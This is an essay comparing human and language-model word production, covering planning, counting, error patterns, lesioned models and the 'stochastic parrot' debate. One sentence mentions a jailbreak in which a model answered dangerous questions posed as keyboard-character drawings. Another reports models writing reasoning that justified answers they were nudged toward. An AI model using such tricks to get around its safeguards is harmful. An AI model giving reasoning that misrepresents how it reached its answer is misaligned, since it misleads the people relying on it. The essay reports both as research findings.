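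| Model | Vectors replaced at the rhyming word | Vectors replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break in the three largest models, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information there. They traced most of the effect to five attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run side by side within a layer. The other models continued to rely on the rhyming word itself.

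A model can still shape a line by using the earlier rhyme as it writes, which would explain the results of Maar and colleagues. It would then be choosing words that lead to a sound, without necessarily having picked the final word. This involves less planning than having *rabbit* ready at the line break, but more than choosing each token without regard to the ending.

These findings don't show that models work out every sentence in advance. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's simple regressions predicted tokens eight positions ahead no better than guesses based on how common each token is. Their test required particular tokens, so a model could still have a rough idea of the topic further ahead. Planning also tended to increase with model size, so current models, which are far more capable than those studied, may plan more.

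### Deciding whether the next word fits

Many texts have a fixed line width, and a model that continues one has to work out when to start a new line. It receives only token numbers, not an image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

In one example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and *tin* would bring it to 46, so the word fits. Adding a space and *aluminum* would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line first. To decide, the model needs the line's current length, the maximum length and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

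The researchers found representations of all three. Some attention heads compare the current line's length with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. Later in the network, features for the remaining space combine with a feature for *aluminum* to make a line break more likely. The model has therefore already prepared the word after the line break when it predicts the break as the next token.

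The model represents the character count as a position along a curve in about six dimensions, with neighboring counts close together. When the researchers replaced the pattern for 42 characters with the patterns for other counts, the model's prediction about the line break changed. When they erased the count, predictions became much worse where a line break was due and hardly changed elsewhere. Recordings of speakers don't provide this kind of causal evidence.

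Models don't use this method for everything they count. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar found similar curves in smaller models for quantities that could be computed from individual tokens, but not for those that required combining information from several positions. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it places line breaks.

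### From a concept to a word

A model can also go through several steps before it produces a single token. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered *Sacramento*. They also found evidence that the model used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

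In another test, Anthropic's researchers asked the model for the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features represented smallness and the request for an opposite in all three languages, while other features selected the language of the answer. Anthropic describes this as a shared space of meanings that the model can translate into particular languages.

This resembles the human stage in which speakers choose a word by its meaning before retrieving its sounds. It also shows that a model can represent something like a message before putting it into words. But in these examples the message came from a question, whereas people can start from a thought nobody has asked about.

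The difference is clearer in longer work. *Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2026) compares a poem by a human poet with one a language model wrote from the same prompt. The poet worked for months and drew on memories and emotional reactions to seemingly unrelated experiences. The model produced a coherent poem with regular meter and rhyme in a few seconds. This is a single case, but it illustrates how much of a person's planning can happen when they aren't writing.

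### What post-training and written reasoning change

Pretraining may put little pressure on models to plan. If a model predicts *a* where the training text has *an accountant*, its next prediction still follows the *an* in the text, so the mistake doesn't make *accountant* harder to predict. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words and the reward depends on the whole answer. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on it to plan.

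So far there is only indirect evidence that rewarding whole answers makes models plan more. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally planned more than their base versions. Nainani and colleagues found that base Gemma-2-2B already planned in programming tasks, but less successfully than the instruction-tuned version. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen an existing ability. Developers often combine several kinds of post-training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of rewarding whole answers.

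A language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, which limits how many steps it can fit between one word and the next. Writing out its reasoning gives it more computation, and the text serves as memory. The model can start the next step from an intermediate result it has written down and use all its layers again. For example, once it has written *Texas*, it can work out the state's capital without also having to work out the state.

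The text can also contain a plan, such as how a poem should end. Maar and colleagues call a written plan explicit and a plan that exists only in the vectors implicit. With an explicit plan, the final answer can follow a decision made hundreds of tokens earlier. People do something similar when they write an outline.

But a model may settle on its answer before it writes out its reasoning. Maar and colleagues cite studies in which researchers nudged models toward wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified them. In those cases, the answer influenced the reasoning that came before it, much as *rabbit* influenced the line leading up to it.

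### Reading and writing with one network

Within a single pass, the vectors at earlier positions stay fixed, just as the emitted tokens do. If a model has prepared *rabbit* at the line break and the line then continues in an unexpected way, the model can't replace that representation. It has to compute a new one at a later position and use that instead.

A language model also applies the same weights in the same order whether it is processing text or generating it. In the hundred-hour recordings of conversation, by contrast, the order of processing reversed between speaking and listening.

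The same network could still behave differently when writing a text than when reading it. Marklová, Milička and colleagues tested this in *Production and Perception in LLMs* (July 2026), using poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They asked the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to write each poem, stopped it after 100 tokens, and recorded the probability of every token. Then they fed the same poem back with a different prompt and recorded the probabilities again. Some of these prompts reworded the request for a poem, while others presented the poem as something to rate or discuss.

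The measure was the average absolute change in a token's probability. In the first comparison, it was 0.010 when the new prompt also asked for a poem and 0.034 when it asked for a rating. The gap narrowed when the researchers used four writing prompts and three reading prompts, because the original two writing prompts had been almost identical. They repeated this larger test on four other models:

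| Model | Change with a reading prompt, relative to another writing prompt |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.80 times |
| EuroLLM-9B | 2.09 times |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 1.72 times |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 1.53 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 2.11 times |

The effect faded as the poem went on. For the first pair of prompts in Llama, this curve describes the change at token x, starting from the tenth token:

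change = 0.0427 × exp(−0.0083x) + 0.0016

It falls from about 0.041 at token 10 to 0.020 at token 100. By then the model has much more of the poem as context, so the prompt matters less. But in Gemma and Qwen, the reading and writing curves didn't converge.

The difference is consistent but modest. Even with a reading prompt, Llama's probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones. The prompts also may not have put the model into a reading mode. "Here is a poem" doesn't specify who wrote it, and a model may predict different words for an unknown poet than for a chatbot. A prompt asking the model to write like a particular poet could change the probabilities just as much. In both conditions, the model computed how likely each token was to come next.

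When people interpret an ambiguous pronoun, they are more likely to link it to the subject of the sentence than when they continue the sentence freely. Marklová and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Suet-Ying Lam and colleagues in which some larger models showed a similar but weaker difference, which could disappear or reverse when the researchers changed the prompt.

### Which human planning effects models share

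People and language models match most closely over short distances. Speakers choose *a* or *an* to fit the word they are about to say, and so does Qwen-3 14B, partly by using features that represent that word. People can also have two candidate words for the same position, like the speaker who blended *switch* and *changed* into "swindged". Similarly, Claude had both *rabbit* and *habit* active at the line break. These findings show that it is possible to look more than one token ahead while producing one token at a time.

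People and language models are less alike in how they plan over longer distances. People sometimes prepare a phrase several words early, and Claude prepared the end of a rhyming line before beginning it. But a rhyme determines where an important word will go and what it should sound like, which ordinary conversation rarely does. Researchers have much less evidence of word-by-word plans in models when there is no such constraint.

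Timing is a larger difference between speakers and language models. Speakers take longer to begin a sentence when its opening phrase contains two nouns rather than one, and under a deadline they can start sooner by planning less. A standard model can take longer over a complicated sentence only by producing more tokens, as it does when it writes out its reasoning.

These experiments also don't reproduce the strongest evidence from slips of the tongue. In "getting your model renosed", the displaced *nose* turned up later in the sentence. Suppressing *rabbit* made Claude choose another ending and adjust the line to suit it, but *rabbit* didn't turn up elsewhere. So a model may prepare a later word without holding a set of chosen words and a separate grammatical frame to put them in.

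## What the mistakes of people and models reveal, from 2023

Differences such as the one between Claude's *rabbit* and the speaker's *renosed* are part of a more general argument. It holds that two systems that work in the same way should make the same mistakes, and that people and language models must work in different ways because their mistakes differ.

In *Humans versus Machines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applies the argument to false statements. People say untrue things because they lie, misremember, fail to think something through, take drugs or suffer from a mental disorder. In his view, none of these causes explains a language model's errors. Everything a model writes, true or false, comes from reconstructing which words are likely in the context, and the model never checks the result. Better training data wouldn't prevent this, he argues, because the process that lets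 a model produce new sentences also produces false ones.

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write that people's mistakes tend to cluster at the edge of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, do worse when tired, and often admit to not knowing. Schneier and Sanders describe a model's mistakes as scattered across all subjects. A model might get calculus wrong or propose that cabbages eat goats, and it makes its mistakes with equal confidence in every subject.

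They concede that some of the models' strange behavior is fairly human. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, as it can change the result of an opinion poll. Models favor familiar place names, and some recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Models also fall for tricks that work on people, such as a user pretending to be someone else. But one group got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words with keyboard characters, a trick no person would fall for.

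Others reply that people also ramble, lose track of what they were saying and make things up. Belshaw, in *Humans exhibit analogues of LLM pathologies*, quotes an essay that describes people as if they were faulty chatbots that forget what a conversation was for, fall back on clichés, contradict themselves without noticing, and put harmony ahead of truth. GPT-5 wrote that list for the essay. Belshaw considers the essay tongue-in-cheek but thinks it points to a wider truth.

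Such loose resemblances are weak evidence that people and models produce language in the same way. "Rambling" could describe a lecturer who has lost her notes or a model stuck on one phrase, and the causes may have nothing in common. Stronger evidence would have to come from comparing specific kinds of mistake.

### Hallucination and confabulation

A language model's hallucination is a fluent false statement. The term is misleading because a person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there. One reader of Marcus's essay prefers *confabulation*, the psychologists' word for a false account that someone gives without intending to deceive.

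Some patients with severe memory loss confabulate freely, and may describe a morning at the office after weeks in a hospital bed. Healthy people also confabulate when they explain their own choices. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They most often picked the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

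Marcus's list mixes these honest errors with lies. Lying is a poor comparison for hallucination because liars know the truth. Misremembering is a better one, and in that respect people and models differ less sharply. Psychologists have long held that people rebuild a memory from fragments and general knowledge each time they recall it. If so, true and false memories come from a single process, as Marcus says a model's true and false statements do.

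His point about checking is stronger. Portillo López cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and other leading models detected few of their own errors and did much worse than people at the same task. But "never" goes too far, because the models that Tao and colleagues tested revised wrong math answers more often than right ones, so they must have had some information about which were wrong. Developers can also let a model search the web or run a calculation before it answers, so that its answer doesn't depend only on which words seem likely.

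Schneier and Sanders give no figures for how widely people's or models' mistakes are spread across subjects. To test their claim, researchers would have to ask people and models the same questions, then record the wrong answers, their subjects, and how often each group answered that it didn't know.

### Slips and invented words

People and models differ most obviously in slips of the tongue and fingers, such as saying "teep a cape" for "keep a tape" or hitting the wrong key. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) looked for such errors by asking people and models for the plurals of invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Nobody can have memorized these plurals, so the answers have to come from some knowledge of how plurals work.

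In English, people and models occasionally made the same mistake, giving *sungus* the plural *sungi*, presumably on the pattern of *fungus* and *fungi*. Only people made typing errors, such as *macumber* for *mucumbers*, turned *fomputer* into *computer*, or added stray words such as *yes*. English was the hardest language for people, and Catalan was the hardest for models. The models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complex its grammar is, which makes sense if models do better in languages with more text to learn from.

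*Sungi* shows that people and models can both extend a pattern too far, though they may have learned the pattern in different ways. The typing errors reveal less about how people choose words, because someone who types *macumber* may have had the right word in mind and missed a key. A model doesn't type, and it produces a common word as a single token with the spelling already correct. It could still misspell an invented word, which usually takes several tokens, by choosing a wrong one.

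The change from *fomputer* to *computer* is more surprising, because in this experiment people made it and the models didn't. Critics would expect a machine that predicts likely words to make this mistake, replacing an unfamiliar word with a familiar one.

### The key to the cabinets are rusty

In *The key to the cabinets are rusty*, the subject *key* is singular, so the verb should be *is*. Linguists call this error "agreement attraction" because the nearby plural *cabinets* seems to attract a plural verb. Speakers make this error more readily than the one in *The key to the cabinet are rusty*, and it slows readers down less.

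One explanation, described in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026), is that a reader who reaches *are* searches memory for a plural noun in subject position. *Key* is in that position but is singular, so the reader sometimes retrieves *cabinets*, which is plural but in the wrong position.

A model's attention step also finds earlier words by how well they match a query, so the same error could have a similar cause. Or the model could have learned the error from people's writing. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested how far the likeness goes by computing the surprisal of each verb in sentences from a 2009 reading experiment, using 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the averages in bits.

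| Sentence | Both nouns singular or both plural | One singular, one plural | Effect of the mismatch on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slogan on the poster(s) *was* | 5.5 | 5.4 | No clear effect |
| The slogan on the poster(s) *were* | 12.7 | 10.4 | Faster reading |
| The slogans on the poster(s) *were* | 5.6 | 5.5 | No clear effect |
| The slogans on the poster(s) *was* | 11.2 | 10.8 | No clear effect |

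The models came close to the human pattern. Surprisal drops sharply only in the second row, the one case in which readers sped up. The plural *posters* makes the wrong verb about five times as probable. But after "The slogan on the posters", *was* is still about 30 times as probable as *were*, so a model that samples tokens according to their probabilities would rarely make this mistake when writing.

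The models matched readers less well on sentences such as *The marines who the officer want to promote*, where the verb should be *wants*. Readers again sped up only when a singular subject had a wrong plural verb and the other noun was plural. Most of the models showed that effect too, but they differed on the other sentences, and none reproduced the whole human pattern. In ten of the 11, a mismatch between the nouns made a correct plural verb easier to predict, although the memory theory implies that a mismatch should make it harder or have no effect. Larger models weren't consistently closer to the readers. The two Gemma models, one of them the largest in the study, were among the furthest from them.

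Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that the models may show attraction only because such errors appear in their training text. If so, the models should do best on constructions in which people often write the error and be less reliable on others. The results roughly fit this prediction. But the models are small, and the study doesn't directly compare the errors that people and models produce, because its human data are reading times.

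Other work finds that people and models have difficulty with broadly similar sentences. According to *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), both generally make more agreement errors when more nouns between the subject and verb differ from the subject in number (singular or plural). *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) also notes that models struggle with complex structures that are hard for people. Any system that has to find the right noun among several might have this trouble, whatever method it uses.

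### Getting stuck in a loop

A model can repeat a sentence until it reaches its length limit. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) had 11 models retell the story of Cinderella, always choosing the most probable next token. With this setting, the base models fell into loops even when undamaged, so the researchers had to add a penalty that lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used.

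Models probably get stuck in loops because each repetition makes another more likely. When a passage occurs twice, a model gives the repeated words probabilities near one, as Oh and Linzen describe. People also repeat sounds or words by mistake, but healthy speakers hardly ever get stuck repeating a sentence. This may be because they remember exact wording less well than models do, and they can also hear that they are repeating themselves.

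This difference in behavior is real, but part of it comes from a setting outside the network that controls how the program picks each token. Drawing tokens at random breaks many loops, because the program eventually picks a word that ends the repetition. If people also choose their words with some randomness, they could avoid loops even if their predictions were much like a model's.

### Mistakes that follow probability

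The best evidence that next-token training affects a model's mistakes comes from tasks where probability shouldn't matter. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns *cat* into *png*. Decoding works the same way whether the hidden message is ordinary or bizarre.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, predicted that models would nevertheless do better when the answer was a likely piece of text. They tested five models on 11 tasks. These are some of GPT-4's results:

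| Task | What varied | Accuracy when probable or common | Accuracy when improbable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a sentence in a shift cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4 also did well with a shift of 13 but poorly with a shift of 12. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the internet. GPT-4 could convert Celsius to Fahrenheit but struggled with a similar formula that has no everyday use. These mistakes suggest that a model's errors have a pattern, though they look random to someone who doesn't know which texts are common.

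McCoy and colleagues compare language models' mistakes to human back pain, which arises because people walk upright on a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. They argue that models make mistakes for a similar reason, because developers train them to predict text and then use them for other work. They conclude that researchers should treat language models as a distinct kind of system and not test them as if they were people.

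Probability affects human mistakes as well. Upadhye and Futrell found that speakers who say the wrong word tend to pick a common one that fits what they have just said. People would probably also decode a cipher faster if the message were an ordinary sentence, because they could guess the ending. But a careful person can go letter by letter and ignore how odd the message is, which GPT-4 evidently didn't do reliably when it answered directly. People and GPT-4 may therefore both have expectations about the text, with people better able to set them aside.

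### Which failures have faded

Later models can work through a problem before answering. The same team tested one of the first, OpenAI's o1, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. But it did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

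o1 still used far more tokens on the second letters, the rare version of the task. A gap in accuracy also reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. Many people would also find reverse order harder.

Models have become better at counting but are still not fully reliable. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that each model could count up to a certain size and then began to fail. Some failures look quite human, as when a model counted in groups, got the full groups right, and made a mistake in the last, incomplete one. In other cases, including 30 of 80 correct answers beyond the models' usual limits, the written reasoning contained no count. The written reasoning may not reflect what the model computed, so it is weak evidence of the model's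 method.

Other well-known failures have become less common. Chatbots no longer routinely miscount the r's in *strawberry*, and Schneier and Sanders had already reported that models were getting better at handling facts in the middle of long documents. One of their readers warned that models two years later would make different mistakes, in different proportions.

The newer models still write by the same loop of scores, softmax and a draw, so if they stop making a mistake that older models made, the loop alone can't have caused it. An argument from failure that uses this mistake to show that people don't generate language token by token therefore relies on a feature of particular models, such as how long they worked on an answer or what their training rewarded.

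### The same mistakes on different puzzles

By late 2026, researchers could compare people with models that reason at least as well on some tests. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. On 400 puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B got 81% right, GPT-OSS-120B got 72% at its highest reasoning effort, and people got about 60% on a single attempt.

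For each wrong answer, the researchers had a language model edit a program that implemented the correct rule until it produced the same wrong grid. This worked for about half of the human errors and 51% to 63% of the models' errors. The edited program gives a rule that the solver might have followed, although other rules could produce the same grid.

In one puzzle, the odd shape out should turn red. Many people colored the rightmost shape instead, which works in the first two examples but not in the third. Relying on the wrong property like this was the most common error for both people and models. Both also tended to adopt rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. GPT-OSS-120B's rules became even simpler when it had less opportunity to reason.

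People and models often failed on different puzzles. Success rates across the puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. In their wrong answers, people more often left out a drawing or coloring step, while the models more often inserted arithmetic that didn't belong.

These are puzzles, not writing, but they expose a weakness in the argument from failure, because the result depends on how finely the mistakes are sorted. People and models make the same types of mistakes, but their mistakes differ when compared puzzle by puzzle. The shared types may come from the task, since any solver with limited time could settle for a simple rule that fits most of the evidence.

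### Damaged brains and damaged models

Neurologists have learned much of what they know about language in the brain from aphasia, the loss or impairment of language after brain damage. The location of the damage affects which errors a patient makes. Researchers can also damage a model and check whether it makes similar errors.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, did this with a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts both images and text. The model and people with aphasia after a stroke took the same picture-naming and sentence-completion tests. The researchers sorted the wrong answers into types. Someone shown a sheep might say *goat*, a word related in meaning, or *sheeb*, which gets the sounds wrong. Other answers were unrelated words, unrecognizable invented words, or words related in both meaning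 and sound, such as *rat* for *cat*. Some patients gave no answer.

To damage the model, the researchers changed some of the weights in one of its 40 layers:

new weight = old weight × (1 + random number)

The researchers varied the layer, the share of weights they changed and the typical size of the random number to make 7,200 damaged versions of the model. Moderate damage mostly produced related and unrelated words, and severe damage often produced no answer. Related words were most common after damage to the middle layers.

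To link errors to places in the brain, the researchers used the patients' scans to fit a regression for each of 24 brain regions. Each regression uses a patient's mix of errors to predict how much of the region is damaged. The predictions were moderately good at best, explaining up to 26% of the variation in damage between patients from picture-naming errors and up to 21% from sentence-completion errors. The researchers then entered each damaged model's mix of errors into the regressions, as if the model were a patient, and got a predicted brain injury.

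To check the prediction, the researchers averaged the actual injuries of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's. They then tested whether the predicted injury resembled this average more than it resembled the average for five patients chosen at random.

| | Picture naming | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the analysis | 214 | 184 |
| Damaged versions in the analysis | 1,987 | 2,228 |
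| Versions that resembled the matched patients more | 1,333 (67.1%) | 1,522 (68.3%) |
| Average gain in correlation | 0.013 | 0.071 |
| Median gain in correlation | 0.073 | 0.081 |

The abstract lists 410 patients, but that is the size of the original database, and many of those patients lacked transcribed errors or adequate scans. If the predicted injuries were unrelated to the matched patients, about half of the versions should have shown a gain, so two-thirds is clearly above chance. But the gains are small, especially the average gain for picture naming.

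A bigger problem is that the match may reflect the regression more than the model. Suppose patients who say *goat* for *sheep* tend to have damage in one region, and patients who say *sheeb* tend to have it in another. A regression trained on these patients will predict damage in the first region for any list full of errors like *goat*, even an invented one, and the patients with the most similar errors will tend to have damage there too. Fridriksson and colleagues maintain that their method didn't guarantee a match, but they compared the model with random patients, not with invented lists of errors.

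The regressions predicted injuries in one of the brain's two main language pathways for models that made mostly meaning errors, and in the other pathway for models that made mostly sound errors. The researchers also acknowledge that this division may not exist in the models, because the regressions were fitted to data from patients who already show it.

The researchers also left out versions that made almost no errors, nearly always failed to answer, or made almost only one type of error. Fewer than a third of the 7,200 versions remained for each test. Excluding these versions is reasonable because they offer little to compare, but it also removes some of the least human-like behavior.

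The clearest difference was in sound errors, which were much rarer in the damaged models than in the patients. Fridriksson and colleagues attribute this to the models' use of tokens. People assemble a word from sounds, and brain damage can disrupt the assembly. A model produces tokens that are whole words or large parts of them, so damage more often leads to a wrong word than to a mangled one. Patients and models also seemed to fail to answer for different reasons. Patients may be trying hard to find a word, while a badly damaged model may be unable to start generating one.

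The study used one model, two tests, and English-speaking patients from a single research center. Fridriksson and another author have ownership interests in companies that hold patents related to the method, and Fridriksson and Newman-Norlund are inventors on a provisional patent application. These ties are a reason to want a replication by a team with no stake in the results, though they don't make the results wrong.

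### Choosing the damage to fit the patient

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compared models with individual stroke survivors. Some kinds of damage to the models reproduced a patient's complete mix of naming errors without training on that patient. The models again made too few errors based on sound, in this case real words that sound like the right one, such as *sheep* for *sheet*.

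There are thousands of ways to damage a model, so one of them may produce errors like a given patient's by chance. A match means more if damage to a particular part of the model reliably causes a particular kind of error. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes picture-naming experiments by Yang and colleagues in which damage to early layers stopped the model from answering, damage to middle layers caused errors of meaning, and damage to late layers produced invented words. Fridriksson and colleagues also found errors of meaning after damage to the middle layers, but their model withstood damage to its early layers fairly well. Together, the two sets of results don't yet establish a consistent relationship between where a model is damaged and what errors it makes.

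In the Cinderella experiments, researchers searched for damage that would make a model sound aphasic. They trained a program on transcripts from people with and without aphasia, and on garbled output that no patient would produce. They then switched off attention heads in seven models until the program classified the model's story as showing the type of aphasia they wanted. This succeeded in 38 of 42 attempts, and experts agreed with the program's labels for 90% of the damaged models' answers. When the search relied on statistical similarity to patients' transcripts instead, the best method succeeded only 10 times.

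Models can be made to sound like someone with aphasia, but the researchers had to search for the damage that would do it, whereas strokes don't select brain tissue to produce a particular diagnosis. Other researchers have damaged models without aiming for a type of aphasia and recorded all the resulting symptoms, including those that patients don't have. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) recommends this approach because the traditional types of aphasia group together people with quite different problems. Roll and colleagues concluded from tests of this kind that the errors of damaged models don't really resemble human aphasia.

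### When a mistake counts as evidence

People make sound errors when speaking and key errors when typing. This doesn't show that they choose words in unrelated ways, because speaking and typing allow different mistakes. Similarly, people and language models could choose words in related ways but make different errors, since models have no mouth or hands and usually read and produce several letters at once.

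Language models also learn from text that contains few slips. Portillo López describes the training text as mostly standardized, edited and formal. Web pages contain typos, but writers correct many of them before publishing, whereas listeners hear a speaker's slips right away. Hardly anyone types a slip of the tongue such as "teep a cape". A model that predicts mostly edited text accurately will therefore give slips a very low probability, however it computes its predictions.

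Probability theory offers a way to judge how much a mistake should count. What matters is how likely the mistake is under each of the rival hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × (probability if they work differently ÷ probability if they work alike)

Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether people and models choose words differently, then learns that models rarely swap sounds. The chance of seeing this might be 0.6 if people and models choose words differently. It might still be 0.5 if they choose words alike, because a system that emits tokens would rarely swap sounds in either case. The odds that they choose words differently become 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2 to 1, which raises the probability only from 50% to about 55%.

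If another mistake has a 0.6 chance of occurring on one hypothesis and a 0.05 chance on the other, seeing it moves even odds to 12 to 1 in favor of the first, a probability of about 92%. All these numbers are invented, but they show why a striking difference can be weak evidence.

A mistake that people and models share can also be strong evidence. Suppose a model wrote something like "getting your model renosed" for "getting your nose remodeled", even though researchers had removed every such slip from its training text. This would be fairly likely if the model, like a speaker, kept word stems separate from the grammatical frame, and very unlikely otherwise. If the chances were 0.6 and 0.05, even odds would become 12 to 1 in favor of a similar process. If the slips had stayed in the training text, the model could have copied the pattern, and the evidence would be much weaker.

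Language models make the same agreement error as people in *The key to the cabinets are*, but this is weak evidence of a shared process, because a model that copied patterns from human text would make it too. Their mismatch with people on *The marines who the officer want to promote* is stronger evidence against a shared process, since a model that searched its memory as people do should have matched them on both sentences.

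Weak evidence can accumulate: 14 independent mistakes, each with a ratio of 1.2, would together match one with a ratio of 12. But the rarity of swapped sounds, the lack of typing errors and the shortage of sound errors in damaged models may all come from the use of tokens, in which case multiplying their ratios would count the same fact three times.

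## The dispute over whether people are next-token predictors, 2022 to 2026

Most of the public argument about people and language models has gone on without the slow work of comparing mistakes one kind at a time. Much of it concerns the phrase "stochastic parrot", from the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned about the costs and biases of ever larger language models. They chose the phrase (*stochastic* means governed by chance) because in their view a language model strings words together according to how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning.

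On December 4, 2022, four days after ChatGPT came out, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023) reports that the linguist Emily Bender, who had coined the phrase, replied that people want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they devalue themselves to match. People kept making the comparison, and Bender (2026) devoted a slide in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* to the question "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?"

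Taken literally, the tweet is wrong about people, because a stochastic parrot by definition ignores meaning and speakers don't. Even when speakers say the wrong word, it is often related in meaning to the one they wanted, such as *light* for *heavy*. People who agree with Altman usually mean two more modest claims, each of which needs its own argument. The first is that a person produces each word from the words before it, as a model does. The second is that a system can work this way and still think.

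### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Alexander Koller had set out the reasoning behind the label in 2020. They argued that a language model receives only form, the strings of words themselves. Meaning connects those strings to something else, such as coconuts, bears or what a speaker intends, so they concluded that a model that has seen only strings can't learn what they mean.

They illustrated this with an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers. It learns to predict one person's replies so well that it can take that person's place. Then the other person reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

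Today's chatbots readily suggest what to do about a bear. A reader of *Linguist vs. Chatbots*, a Language Hat post about Weil's profile, argued that the octopus story was never convincing, because most people have never fought a bear either and their suggestions would come mainly from things they had heard. The reader also objected that saying the octopus "has no referents" assumes what the story is supposed to prove. A predictor might do well because it has built a model of the world, and only research can show whether it has.

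Bender can answer that giving useful advice isn't the same as meaning it. In one of her examples, someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it's raining. The other person says yes, but then denies having recommended an umbrella. The answer doesn't make clear what the speaker was recommending, so the listener has to work out the speaker's intention. If meaning depends on intentions, a chatbot's advice about bears may mean something only to its reader. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, treats a word's meaning more broadly, as a description of the contexts in which it appears. By that standard, a model knows a great deal about meaning.

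The label also no longer fits the systems people apply it to. According to *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, the 2021 paper defined language models as systems trained to predict strings. Such systems are no longer at the frontier, and the paper's premises don't cover models trained on images or by reinforcement learning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* adds that "haphazardly stitching together" words describes simple word chains, such as Shannon's, well, but not a model like GPT-2.

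None of this bears directly on people. Bender could be wrong about models and still be right that speakers do something else.

### Barenholtz's argument from sufficiency

The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz has argued at length that people generate language the way models do. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, published in May 2026, he imagines archaeologists finding clay tablets in an unknown script. Nobody can read them, but someone writes a program that correctly predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. The tablets stand for the internet and the program for a language model. The model has never seen red. It has been trained only on text, where *red* tends to appear near words such as *blood*, *firetruck* and *stop*, yet it can learn to talk. Barenholtz concludes that the text must already contain the structure needed to continue it, a property he calls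 autogenerative.

That much is hard to dispute, but the next step is contentious. Barenholtz argues that if language contains everything needed to produce more of it, it would be surprising if people used an entirely different mechanism. He concludes that people probably generate words from previous words too.

Tides show why this step is risky. From a long record of the water level in a harbor, a program can learn to predict the next hour's level from the previous ones. The record contains enough structure for this, but the water rises and falls because the moon and the sun pull on it, and their pull produces the regularities in the record. Regularities in text could likewise come from people who had something to say and planned how to say it.

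The success of language models is still some evidence that people are word predictors, because it shows that a word predictor can produce fluent English. If none could, people couldn't be word predictors. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, use the models in roughly this way, as working proofs that a system can learn language from usage, but not as a replacement for linguistic theory.

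Once the objection is gone, though, the models' success is only weak evidence that people are word predictors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word predictor trained on trillions of words had a 0.9 chance of becoming fluent if people are word predictors and a 0.7 chance if they aren't. Its success would then move even odds to only about 1.3 to 1 in favor of people being word predictors. The real chances can't be very far apart either, because a machine trained on that much text might well become fluent however people produce language.

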